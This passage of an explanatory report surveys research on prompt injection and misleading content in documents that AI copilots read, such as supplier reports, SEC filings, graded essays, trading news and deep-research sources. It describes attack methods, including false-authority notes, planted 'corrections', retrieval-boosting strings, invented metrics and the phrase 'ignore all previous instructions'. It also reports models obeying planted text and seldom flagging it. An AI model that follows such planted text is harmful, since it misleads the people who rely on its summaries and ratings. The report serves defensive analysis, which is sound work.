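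PhantomLint gave three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, a rate of 0.09%. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, most of them CVs and preprints. The second result is weaker evidence because Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list, so documents with unusual wording were less likely to enter the sample. The tool would examine a hidden sentence claiming that supplier B had passed an audit only if the sentence resembled a listed phrase. It could therefore miss most of the planted text in Liu and Ming's study, which consisted of ordinary claims. PhantomLint is also slow, averaging 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

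A third approach is to train a classifier on examples. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents and planted hidden instructions in a third of them. Their best detector uses both the file's structure and its extracted text. On 2,919 held-out files, it caught 971 of 973 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the malicious files.

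These results are weak evidence about real reports. Every base document was a synthetic single page from one of 14 templates, and the same software planted all the instructions. A simple word-counting classifier achieved a perfect score, partly by recognising marker words that the software had added to each planted passage. Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted that result and removed the markers before training their own detector. When they withheld one kind of attack from training, in which scattered letters spell out a message, the detector ranked the malicious file above its clean version only 42% of the time, worse than chance. They do not claim that the detector would work on documents outside the benchmark.

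### What an alert is worth

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose a firm scans 100,000 documents, one in 1,000 of which is malicious, and the scanner catches all 100 malicious files. Suppose it also flags 0.74% of the clean files, the sum of Liu and Ming's rates for replaced meanings and hidden text on web PDFs. The 99,900 clean files then produce about 739 alerts, so only 100 of the 839 alerts, or 12%, are real.

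In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of clean documents that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same calculation for the other two tools, again with one malicious document in 1,000, gives very different results:

| Check | Clean files flagged | Time per file | Share of alerts that are real |
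|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ming's scanner, two rule families | up to 0.74% of web PDFs | under 0.3 seconds | 12% |
| PhantomLint | 0.09% of conference papers | 68 seconds | 52% |
| CrackedPDFs detector | 4.0% of synthetic pages | not reported | 2% |

The detector with the F1 score of 0.960 performs worst. A third of its test files were malicious, so it raised only 78 false alarms compared with 971 correct ones. In the imagined collection of 100,000 documents, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms and 100 correct ones.

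The rows are not strictly comparable because each team used different documents and a different computer. The 0.74% is an upper bound because some files may have triggered both kinds of alert. If the overlap were complete, the rate would be 0.46% and about 18% of alerts would be real. Liu and Ming treated the web PDFs as harmless but did not report checking the 37 or fewer that triggered these alerts, and a few of those could contain deliberate manipulation. PhantomLint's rate is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Assuming that each tool catches nearly everything makes all of them look better.

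The share of malicious files matters even more, but nobody knows what it is for supplier reports. If one file in 100 were malicious, close to the rate Zhang and colleagues found for hidden text in résumés, 58% of the first scanner's alerts would be real. If it were one in 10,000, about 1% of them would be real.

Having only 12% of alerts be correct is tolerable if a person reviews them. The firm would get about eight alerts per 1,000 documents, and a reviewer could compare each flagged passage with the visible page. An analyst comparing nine clean files would see a false alert about one time in fifteen. Automatic rejection would be worse, because most of the rejected files would be clean and the analyst would still need them.

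### Hidden markup in US filings

Companies generally file their annual reports with the SEC as HTML, the format of web pages, and these files contain a lot of hidden text that the rules allow or expect.

The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2024), which sets the technical rules for the EDGAR filing system, allows HTML comments, which browsers do not display. EDGAR does not scan filings for what the manual calls "extraneous" information, such as editorial comments, tracked changes and deleted text left behind by word-processing software. The SEC asks companies to remove this material before they file, but a comment left over from drafting can still end up in the public filing by accident.

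Most of the legitimate hidden markup comes from Inline XBRL. XBRL is a format that labels financial figures so that software can read them, and Inline XBRL puts the labels into the same HTML page that people read. According to an SEC staff report (2026), the Commission adopted amendments in 2018 that phased in Inline XBRL for operating companies' financial statements. The filing manual instructs companies to place the Inline XBRL header inside a block that browsers do not display, so a compliant filing contains hidden content.

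The manual also limits which facts a company may hide:

- Facts about the document and the company, other than those that belong on the cover page, may always be in the hidden section.
- Most other facts should not be there if software can derive the required value from words on the page. Dates and amounts are typical examples.
- Facts that software can't derive this way may be there, but the company should link each one to a place on the page, so that the SEC's own viewer displays it.

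These rules come from the July 2024 edition. The SEC has since moved them from that chapter to a separate technical guide, which contains "that same information" according to the Federal Register (2026).

Companies sometimes break the rules by accident. EDGAR issues a warning when a hidden fact could have been on the page, and insightsoftware's *Hidden Fact Eligible for Transform EDGAR Warning*, a help page for filing software, lists a shifted bookmark among the usual causes. *How do I create a hidden fact?*, from the software company Novaworks, gives an example of a legitimate need for one, a figure that appears in two places with different rounding, but advises companies to use hidden facts sparingly.

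The labelled data can also be wrong without any attack. SEC staff reviewing annual reports for the 2024 fiscal year found a filing that gave the value of the company's publicly held shares as $78 million on the page and $78 in the XBRL data. A copilot that used the labelled figure would understate the value by a factor of a million.

PDFs play a smaller part in EDGAR, but they carry the same risk. With a few exceptions, a PDF that the SEC accepts as an official document must contain text, not just page images, so its text layer can always differ from the visible page.

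Practically every Inline XBRL filing has a hidden header, so a scanner that flags any hidden text would flag practically every filing. If one filing in 1,000 contained a planted instruction, only one alert in 1,000 would be real, which is no better than picking filings at random. Exempting the header would remove most of the alerts, but then nobody would inspect that part of the file.

It makes more sense to check what the hidden text contains. The hidden section normally holds dates, codes and amounts, so a sentence addressed to an AI reader would be unusual. PhantomLint works roughly this way. It looks for suspicious wording before checking whether the words are visible, and it can read HTML. However, Murray did not test it on SEC filings, and its list of phrases would need to include requests that a company might plausibly make.

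A firm doesn't have to judge whether hidden text is innocent if it gives the copilot only the words a person could see on the displayed page. This removes comments, hidden facts and white text. The copilot loses the machine-readable labels, but it can still read the figures the company printed in its accounts.

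## What planted instructions do to summaries, ratings and compliance records

Suppose supplier B's planted sentence is in the extracted text and no scanner has flagged it. It changes the memo only if it reaches the model and the model follows it. If the copilot uses retrieval, the search must first select the passage containing the sentence. Most earlier experiments skipped this step by putting the planted text directly into the model's context.

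### Getting past the search

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would return planted documents from 11 standard collections, which cover subjects such as finance, news and medicine and hold between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one document telling the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". The planted document was never among the five that the search returned, because its instruction had nothing to do with the question and genuine documents on the subject always ranked higher.

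An attacker can make a planted document more likely to be retrieved. Chang and colleagues used an automated search to find a short string of tokens that raises the document's similarity to the question, as measured by the embedding model. With that string in front of the planted instruction, the document reached the top five results nearly every time in most collections. Repeating the question in front of the instruction worked less well. But the string has to suit the embedding model. In one pairing, a string built for one model got the document retrieved only 10% of the time on another, so an attacker who doesn't know which embedding model the assistant uses has to guess.

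Supplier B probably doesn't need such a string. In the experiment, the order was a separate document competing with thousands of documents by other people, whereas B can plant its sentence beside the answer to an obvious question. Chang and colleagues also found that planted text had the most trouble where the collection held many documents close to the question. For a question about B's breaches, the closest competitors are other passages from B's own files. The search is therefore a weaker obstacle to a supplier whose documents the analyst is asking about than to a stranger who drops an instruction into a large shared library. This is an inference from the experiment's design, which did not include a sentence planted inside a relevant passage.

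The attacker's main difficulty was getting the search to return the planted document. Once it did, most of the 11 freely downloadable models in the study gave the fixed answer on nearly every collection.

### Quotes, data sheets and safety records

In the experiment closest to the supplier comparison, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, November 2026) gave language models the kinds of document that suppliers and factories produce and asked for a structured record of each. In the procurement task, the models extracted compliance data from a vendor's reply to a request for a quote and put it into a fixed format. In the other five tasks, they converted product data sheets into a standard description, summarised hazards from suppliers' safety data sheets, wrote maintenance orders, wrote quality inspection reports and classified shipments for customs.

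The researchers planted requests asking the model to do one of five things: ignore part of its task and do something else (override), leave out something it should report (suppression), replace a true statement with a false one (falsification), abandon the required format, or reveal information it should withhold. They put half of the requests at a random place inside the document and half at the end of the prompt, which an outside supplier normally can't edit. They designed each request to leave a recognisable trace in the output, such as a set phrase, and used a program to search for it.

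Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 73.2% for requests at the end of the prompt and 57.0% for those inside the document. The second figure is more relevant to a planted supplier report. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request at the end has more influence because it is closer to where the model starts writing.

The attack success rate varied only modestly by document type, from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for product descriptions and quality inspection, with procurement at 62.8%. It varied much more by model. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral-7B, three small models that a firm can run itself. The rate was 55.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Because the rate depends so much on the model, the 65.1% average is a poor estimate for any particular copilot.

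The results also depended on what the planted text requested:

| Planted request | All models, lowest to highest task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the task | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |
| Suppress a fact | 27–78% | about 63% | 5% |
| Falsify a fact | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Break the format | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Reveal information | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |

The 63% is calculated from GPT-4o's overall average and its other four rates. Falsification was the most successful request in every task, with its lowest success rate, 74%, in procurement. It accounted for roughly 54 of the 64 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet.

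Watson and colleagues offer a likely reason. An override request openly asks the model to break its instructions, while a falsification request tells it that a value is wrong and supplies another, as people do when they use these models in ordinary work. Genuine business documents are also full of corrections, such as a revised quote or a note that a later test replaces an earlier one. The researchers did not test this explanation, but because corrections don't look like attacks, it fits the view of Ye and colleagues that present defences rely mostly on recognising what common attacks look like.

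Claude Sonnet sometimes reported suspicious content. In one procurement run, the planted text was meant to change a quoted price to one cent. The model kept the real total of $11,040 and wrote in the compliance flags field that it had ignored a suspected injection. In another run, it warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place in the document, but leaked the number by copying it into the warning.

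### How far the procurement figures can be trusted

Watson and colleagues generated the test documents with software and corrected them by hand, because real ones are often confidential. Each task had only five documents, and the models received them as plain text, so the experiment did not test the effects of PDF extraction. Four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier.

The 10.7% result for the fifth model could belong to either Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which appears in the list of models, or Claude Sonnet 5, which appears in the results. Anthropic reports in its system card for Sonnet 5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) that the newer model resists prompt injection better.

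The number of trials doesn't match the description either. Six tasks, five documents, five models, two positions, five kinds of request and three wordings of each make 4,500 trials, but the paper reports 3,000. The published results are consistent with 3,000. If each task had 500 trials and each model had 600, the percentages give exactly 1,953 successes whether counted by task or by model. Two wordings of each request would also make 3,000 trials, so the error is probably in the description.

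The scoring is a bigger concern. A program that looks for the planted price anywhere in the output could count a warning as a successful attack if the warning quotes that price. The researchers did not check how accurate the models' records were without an attack. If a model would have left out a defect anyway, the program could attribute the omission to the planted text. Both problems would make the rates too high, and the second makes the suppression figures the least certain in the table.

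### Grades and shortlists

A compliance record mostly restates facts, but the analyst's memo also includes a judgement about which supplier is best. Two other 2026 studies measured how planted text changes a model's judgement of a document.

*This is an Excellent Paper*, a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School (Wanjura, Shapiro et al., 2026), describes an experiment in which models graded 72 student essays and 72 longer research papers on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model graded each essay and paper ten times without planted text and ten times in each of six versions that had a short or long instruction at the beginning, middle or end. The short instruction was one sentence telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and give full marks. The long one was a paragraph that claimed absolute authority and demanded a perfect score on every criterion.

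Across roughly 40,000 trials, the instructions raised the grades given by three leading model families by an average of 2.6 percentage points, about a quarter of a mark out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed and GPT-5.2's changed only slightly. But on the research papers, instructions at the beginning or middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's grades by more than 10 points, while those at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, gave nearly 20 points more on average. The long instruction had more than twice the effect of the short one on the leading models, although both effects were small.

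The leading models mentioned the planted text in only 1.4% of trials, with a rate of 2.3% for the short instruction and 0.6% for the long one. Part of the difference may come from the end of the long instruction, which told the model to give full points without mentioning the message. At these rates, an analyst whose copilot resists supplier B's instruction will usually not find out that B planted it. Claude Sonnet's warnings in the procurement test may be partly due to the record format, which had a field for them.

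The Wharton result is reassuring, but the instructions it tested were crude. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested more plausible ones on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It has four tasks (reviewing academic papers, screening CVs, summarising email threads and reviewing code), each with 100 generated documents and a set of real ones. It compares familiar attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, with text presented as coming from someone in authority. For example, a message planted in a paper under review claims that the conference organisers have already decided to accept the paper and that the reviewer should rate it highly to be consistent.

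The difference is easiest to see on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Attacker's goal | No planted text | Familiar attacks combined | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper gets 8 or 9 out of 9 | 1% | 60% | 79% |
| CV makes the shortlist | 5% | 29% | 98% |
| Email summary includes attacker's link | 0% | 2% | 68% |
| Code change gets approval | 27% | 41% | 86% |

The first column shows how often the model produced the attacker's preferred result without any planted text. The procurement experiment has no such figure. This baseline matters most for code review, where GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the changes with no planted text.

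On GPT-5.6, a much newer model, the false-authority text succeeded 61% of the time on average across the four tasks, compared with 8% without it. On Qwen3.5-9B it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 10%. The Wharton study tested only blunt instructions and did not include GPT-5.6, so its results are compatible with these. Together they suggest that recent models have learned to ignore "give this full marks" but can still accept the same request when it appears to come from the user's own side. In the supplier comparison, B's questionnaire answers might include a note, supposedly from the analyst's procurement department, stating that B has already passed the department's review. Such a note combines an instruction with a false claim, and the claim alone could mislead the model.

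The studies also differ on where planted text works best, so a firm can't protect itself by checking only the first or last pages. In LongPIBench, planted text worked better in the middle and at the end of a document than at the beginning. In the Wharton study, it worked best at the beginning for the leading models overall, but at the end for GPT-4o mini.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

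The main defence inside the model is an instruction hierarchy. Developers train the model to put their instructions above the user's, and to treat commands in documents and tool results as information with no authority. During training, they give the model many examples of conflicting instructions from different sources and reward it for following the right one.

OpenAI generates many of these conflicts automatically. An attacking model called GPT-Red writes injections, and the model in training learns to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions, and resistance to malicious instructions in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* attributes the lower figure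 to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore failed against 3.77% of malicious instructions in outside content, compared with about 0.05% of users' override attempts, according to TechRepublic. The article adds that these percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not give the chance of a breach in real use.

Training a model to resist planted instructions can protect it less on long documents. Liu and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B given this extra training. On three older benchmarks, with inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. On LongPIBench, which has longer inputs, they succeeded 78% of the time overall, ranging from 40% for email summaries to 100% for paper reviews and CVs.

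Some of the increase may come from better wording rather than length. The paper describes this comparison as using the same combined attack throughout, but the 78% matches its separate results for the more effective false-authority text. Liu and colleagues did find in a controlled test that adding harmless text has an effect of its own, though they don't know whether the extra text dilutes the model's training or whether the position of the instruction matters. They also caution that a larger 70-billion-parameter version might do better.

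Separate detectors were unreliable. On the generated papers, DataSentinel caught every attack but also flagged every clean paper. The first version of PromptGuard flagged only 4% of clean papers but missed 62% of the attacks in papers and 98% of those in emails. The most effective defence in the benchmark locates the planted passage and deletes it before the model reads the document, but attacks still succeeded 45% of the time.

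Better training may not fully protect a model from planted text that gives false information. An instruction hierarchy determines whose instructions the model follows, but vendor B is the proper source for its own price. If B's quote states one price on page 3 and a "corrected" price in planted text on page 9, both come from B and have the same rank. A model that ignores every command in the document still has to choose between the two prices, and choosing the later one is often right.

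### What the developers' own tests measure

Most of the latest figures from developers, which look much better than those in LongPIBench, measure something different. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra in coding, tool use and computer use, aiming to cause harmful actions including data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

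Anthropic's models do well on tests of the same kind. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different attacks, so the 2.0% and 8.5% don't show which model is safer. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, covers the subject under the heading "Prompt Injection in Agentic Systems", judging by the contents list of Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

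Results after 15 attempts are more useful here than per-attempt averages, because B can try different wordings on the same commercial models before it sends the report and needs only one that works.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on actions. It simulates 31 financial workflows in areas such as lending, insurance and payments, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the state of the business system, for instance through a fraudulent approval. The average success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% against Qwen3-Max. An attacker who could choose among eight techniques could exploit 26% of the planned weaknesses with Haiku 4.5, about four times the average rate for that model.

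None of these tests counts a summary that leaves out a breach or a rating that is a little too high as a successful attack. Planted text succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's test and 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 in LongPIBench. The attacker's goal may not explain the whole gap, because the tests also differ in wording, length and set-up, with LongPIBench giving the model one long document in a single call with no tools. But the goal could plausibly matter, because an unauthorised payment is plainly wrong and therefore easy to score and to train against. A memo that is too favourable to B resembles an ordinary judgement, and a grader would need to know what the model would have written without the planted text.

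A planted instruction can also hurt the company it promotes. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked models, in Korean, to recommend wireless earbuds and supplied 40 documents in the form of search results. One blog post repeatedly ordered the model to recommend a particular pair. In safety-trained models, such orders could suppress the brand instead. B therefore has a reason to avoid blatant instructions, since the copilot might mark B down for them. A dishonest competitor could also be tempted to plant a clumsy advertisement for B in a document that the analyst will read, although the experiment did not test that.

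### Two sentences in supplier B's report

Suppose B's security report gives B's average time to fix a critical software flaw as 45 days, and discloses a breach on page 80. B plants a sentence next to the 45-day figure, worded as a correction, that gives the average as 7 days. It also plants an instruction next to the breach to leave past incidents out of summaries.

If both sentences reach the model, they would probably work most of the time on the three small models. On GPT-4o, the procurement experiment suggests that the memo would nearly always include the false figure and would omit the breach in more than half of the runs. On Claude Sonnet, the memo would include the false figure in a little under half of the runs and omit the breach in about one in 20. These rates combine all six tasks and both positions, so they may be somewhat high for text inside a document. The developers' published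 results for the newest models don't include a rate for either sentence.

The false figure works more often, but the colleague can catch it by opening the cited page and seeing 45. If the summary omits a breach, the colleague has nothing to check.

Watson and colleagues recommend checking generated records against several sources. This would help with the 45-day figure only if one of the sources is independent of B, because B also wrote its filing and its questionnaire answers. To find the breach, the analyst can ask a direct question about each supplier, such as whether the report discloses any security incident and on which page. Summaries normally leave things out, so an instruction to omit the breach barely conflicts with the task. Omitting it in reply to a direct question would make the answer false, and a well-trained model should be less likely to do that. No experiment described here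 has measured how much direct questions help.

The firm can measure the effect of planted instructions on its own copilot. It could make two copies of an old supplier report, adding a false correction to one and a request to omit an incident to the other, and have the copilot summarise the original and both copies ten times each. It could then repeat the test with the direct question. The runs on the original would show how often the copilot gets the figure wrong or leaves out the incident without planted text, and the firm could subtract those rates from the rates for the altered copies.

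## Misleading statements that contain no instruction

Supplier B can get a false repair time into the memo without hiding text or planting an instruction. It can state in its security report, in ordinary type, that it fixes critical flaws in 7 days on average, when the true figure is 45. The extracted text matches the page, so a scanner has nothing to flag, and the sentence contains no command for a well-trained model to ignore. The copilot's task is to use figures like this one, so the 7 days can end up in the memo.

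*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes experiments in which planted records gave Claude Opus 5 false answers to a small artificial task. The paper notes that adopting these answers could count as competent work, because the model had no other evidence that the records were false.

A filter that reads only the text can't solve the problem. Wang and Saxena give the example of a report that a company's chief executive was arrested overnight. A true report and a false one can have the same wording, so a filter that catches more false reports will also block about as many more true ones. A better check needs information from outside the text, such as a second source, evidence of who issued the statement, or data the copilot already has.

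### Fabricated news and a trading agent

Wang and Saxena tested an AI agent that trades 15 US shares. It ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model they chose because retail traders need something fast and cheap. The agent used prices, technical indicators and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. They planted one item in the news and counted the attack as a success whenever the agent's order changed.

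Fabricated or slanted news changed the order in 62% of 3,750 runs, while planted instructions changed it in 14% of 3,000. When the researchers repeated 150 runs with nothing planted, the order never changed. Some of the instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have, and excluding those raises the 14% to 16%. The gap is still large, but it was measured on an agent with one narrow task, which it rarely abandoned when told to ignore its instructions. Planted instructions were much more effective in the experiment on supplier documents, where requests to falsify a fact worked best.

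Concrete false facts succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 51% for vague claims about the market's mood. Two items of about 30 words changed the order for all 15 shares in every run. One was about an arrested chief executive, and the other was about a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Removing either the source or the urgent wording from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence it can verify.

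That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The researchers tested each wording of a story on one share, with five runs. The "source" words they removed included a mention of a trading halt, which is itself a fact, so removing them also weakened the story's content. Still, if signs of credibility matter this much, B's report already has them, because it carries a company's name and looks like the formal document the customer requested.

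Larger models did better, but not consistently. The researchers gave three OpenAI models five of the strongest items on five shares:

| Planted item | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact (two items) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claim about market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake panel of indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Fake agreement among sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five items | 65% | 44% | 45% |

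GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators and the fake agreement, which contradicted market data it already had, but it had no data that contradicted an arrest. GPT-5 resisted false facts better than GPT-4o but accepted more of the other items, though the three middle rows are based on only 15 runs per model.

The planted item in these tests carried a label marking it as adversarial, which a real false statement would not have. When Wang and Saxena presented the item as an ordinary headline instead, it changed the orders of four cheaper models from three companies in 46% to 72% of runs. It changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders in 0% of runs with the label and 46% without it. The researchers tested none of the strongest current models.

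A trading agent has to act on news within seconds, while a copilot can write "B reports an average of 7 days" and leave the judgement to the reader. The 62% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a false statement would lead to a misleading memo.

### False conclusions in research reports

A closer comparison is *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested deep research agents. These agents search many times and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers' software, MisKnow-Agent, chose a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it that contained no instructions for the research agents. The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three different models. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely quoted or rejected it.

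No reports reached the false conclusion when no documents were planted, but 54.7% did with one planted document and 61.0% did with three. Planting more than three did not raise the rate further.

Documents were more persuasive when they appeared to come from an institution of higher standing. The adoption rate was 61.0% for high standing, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. Google's Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to low standing, with rates of 54% for high, 46% for medium and 8% for low. Format mattered even more for the open-source agents. Documents written like research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts.

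A formal paper from a respected institution usually deserves more trust than a social media post, but anyone can imitate the format. A supplier doesn't need to imitate it, because its customers already expect a formal report.

Timing had the largest effect. 40.5% of reports adopted the false document's conclusion when the document was available from the start, compared with 85.5% when the agent received it just before writing. Zhu and colleagues think later research gives an agent chances to contradict or replace what it read early. A copilot that reads the analyst's nine files and then writes the memo does no later research, so it is closer to the 85.5% case.

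### Changing what the copilot looks for

A deep research agent uses what it has read to decide what to search for next, so an early document can affect the agent's questions as well as its answers. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built sets of five false documents to exploit this. Each document argues step by step from an uncontroversial premise to a false claim, which the next document uses as a premise.

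In one example, the user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that a fringe method called sonofusion was taking over. The agent added sonofusion to its list of research questions, and its search on that question returned more planted documents.

To measure the damage, Pan and colleagues took 30 claims from each finished report and checked which ones matched the planted documents. They weighted the claims by how much they expected each kind to influence a reader, from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. The score is the total weight of the matching claims divided by the total weight of all 30. With five planted documents alongside ordinary web results, the score averaged 26.4% over 25 questions.

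They then separated the effect of the research plan from the amount of planted text:

| Research plan taken from a run with | One planted document in later searches | Five planted documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Under the first plan, adding four more false documents made no difference because the agent's searches weren't ones that would find them. The second plan raised the score even when only one planted document remained. The bottom-right cell repeats the conditions that gave 26.4% in the main experiment, so differences of about three points may be noise. Changing the plan had a larger effect. The simulation left out some of the ways a real search engine ranks pages, and the researchers treat their scores for planted web pages as an upper bound.

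A supplier could redirect a comparison with less effort. In 3,520 test runs for *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted an invented evaluation metric without any instructions. The attacker's product became the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Under the same budget, planted instructions and ordinary optimisation for AI search had almost no effect.

In the supplier comparison, B could introduce a "containment readiness score" in its security report, explain why buyers should care about it, and give itself 94 out of 100. The copilot might then add a row for the score and leave it blank for A and C. If B calculated the score as described, nothing in the report would be false.

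### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies adapted their filings to software long before language models read them. According to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to about 165 million in 2016 (78%).

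*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied how companies responded to software reading their filings. Those that expected many machine readers made their filings easier for software to parse, for example by marking tables clearly. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and trading software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then used the listed words less, relative to close synonyms that were not on the list.

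Better business results can't easily explain that pattern, since a company with less bad news would have needed fewer of both. But the effect was small. NBER reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's share of machine downloads was associated with a drop in listed negative words equal to 0.1% of the text.

Avoiding listed words is less useful against a language model, which can recognise bad news in any wording, but the order of the text can still matter. Bloomberg Government reports that Bradford Levy's students in Chicago shift a model's response by reordering a filing, but it gives no figures for the size of the shift. A company has less freedom than the students because a real 10-K has a set order, but a supplier's security report does not.

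Experiments on related tasks suggest that the effect could be large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models had to choose the better of two summaries. Swapping their order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. A copilot that compares suppliers two at a time could have the same weakness.

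Simply making a filing longer can reduce the effect of bad news on a model's judgment. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) added a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, to material from 12 companies' filings and asked a model how likely it was to sell the shares. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. When they added unrelated text to lengthen the filing to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, the paragraph had no more effect than neutral filler.

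The model could still find the paragraph in the longest filings. When Liu and Liu asked about it directly, the model answered correctly for all 12 companies. They got a similar result with real disclosures in 20 complete 10-Ks. With the largest freely downloadable model they tested, the effect persisted in longer filings and was 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, but a hundred-page annual filing can be longer than that. If B discloses its breach on page 80 of a very long report, the copilot may describe the breach accurately when the analyst asks and still rate B as though it had never happened.

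Summaries can also remove the caveats that qualify a company's good news. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise the management discussion in 300 quarterly filings. Other models then judged each company's prospects from the original or from the summary. The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the same model read the original again. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. Nobody had tampered with these filings. A company can publish a flattering figure with the necessary qualification, and the summary may keep only the figure. An earlier study of ChatGPT, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), found that summaries also exaggerate the original's tone, whether positive or negative.

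Models can adopt an author's sincere optimism too. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, of which 72% were positive about the shares and 0.3% negative. They gave models the reports with and without the opening sentence, which states the analyst's rating, and asked for the models' own ratings. GPT-5's ratings matched the analysts' 87.4% of the time without the sentence and 94.6% with it. With the sentence, the models' ratings matched the shares' later performance about 33% of the time, about as often as random guesses among three ratings would.

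Some companies may respond to AI readers by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that companies whose disclosures receive more AI processing cut back on voluntary disclosure after ChatGPT's launch. One proposed reason is that investors can't tell whether a fact is missing because the company withheld it or because the AI made a mistake.

A report's file format also affects whose account a chatbot uses. *Study*, from the Austrian university USTP, found that annual reports in HTML were three times as likely as PDFs to appear in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT used outside sources in 24% of cases when the report was a PDF and 7% when it was HTML. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) presents this kind of finding as advice for investor-relations staff. Publishing in HTML is lawful and probably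 makes the chatbot's figures more accurate, but it also gives the company's own version more weight.

### Where emphasis ends and deception begins

Clear headings help every reader, and a false repair time is deceptive whether a person or a model reads it. Reordering a report to exploit a model's weakness is harder to classify, because the report still contains the same facts.

One test is whether a careful person who read the whole document would come away with a false belief. A false repair time fails this test, and so does a true figure missing a caveat that would change its meaning. Reordering the document passes, even though a supplier that arranges its report for AI assistants does so because it expects nobody to read the whole document.

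Another test is whether the author would have made the same choice if only humans were going to read the document. Putting good news first passes, since companies have always done that, while moving the disclosure of a breach to wherever models are most likely to overlook it fails. This test matches the intuition that something is wrong with the second choice, but it depends on motive, and a supplier can nearly always give an innocent reason for the order of its sections.

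Judge Spader's reasoning in the Elliott case applies only partly to the order of a report's sections, because it concerned hidden text and anyone can see the order. Levy wants the SEC to pay more attention to managers who try to bias what investors learn through AI, according to Bloomberg Government.

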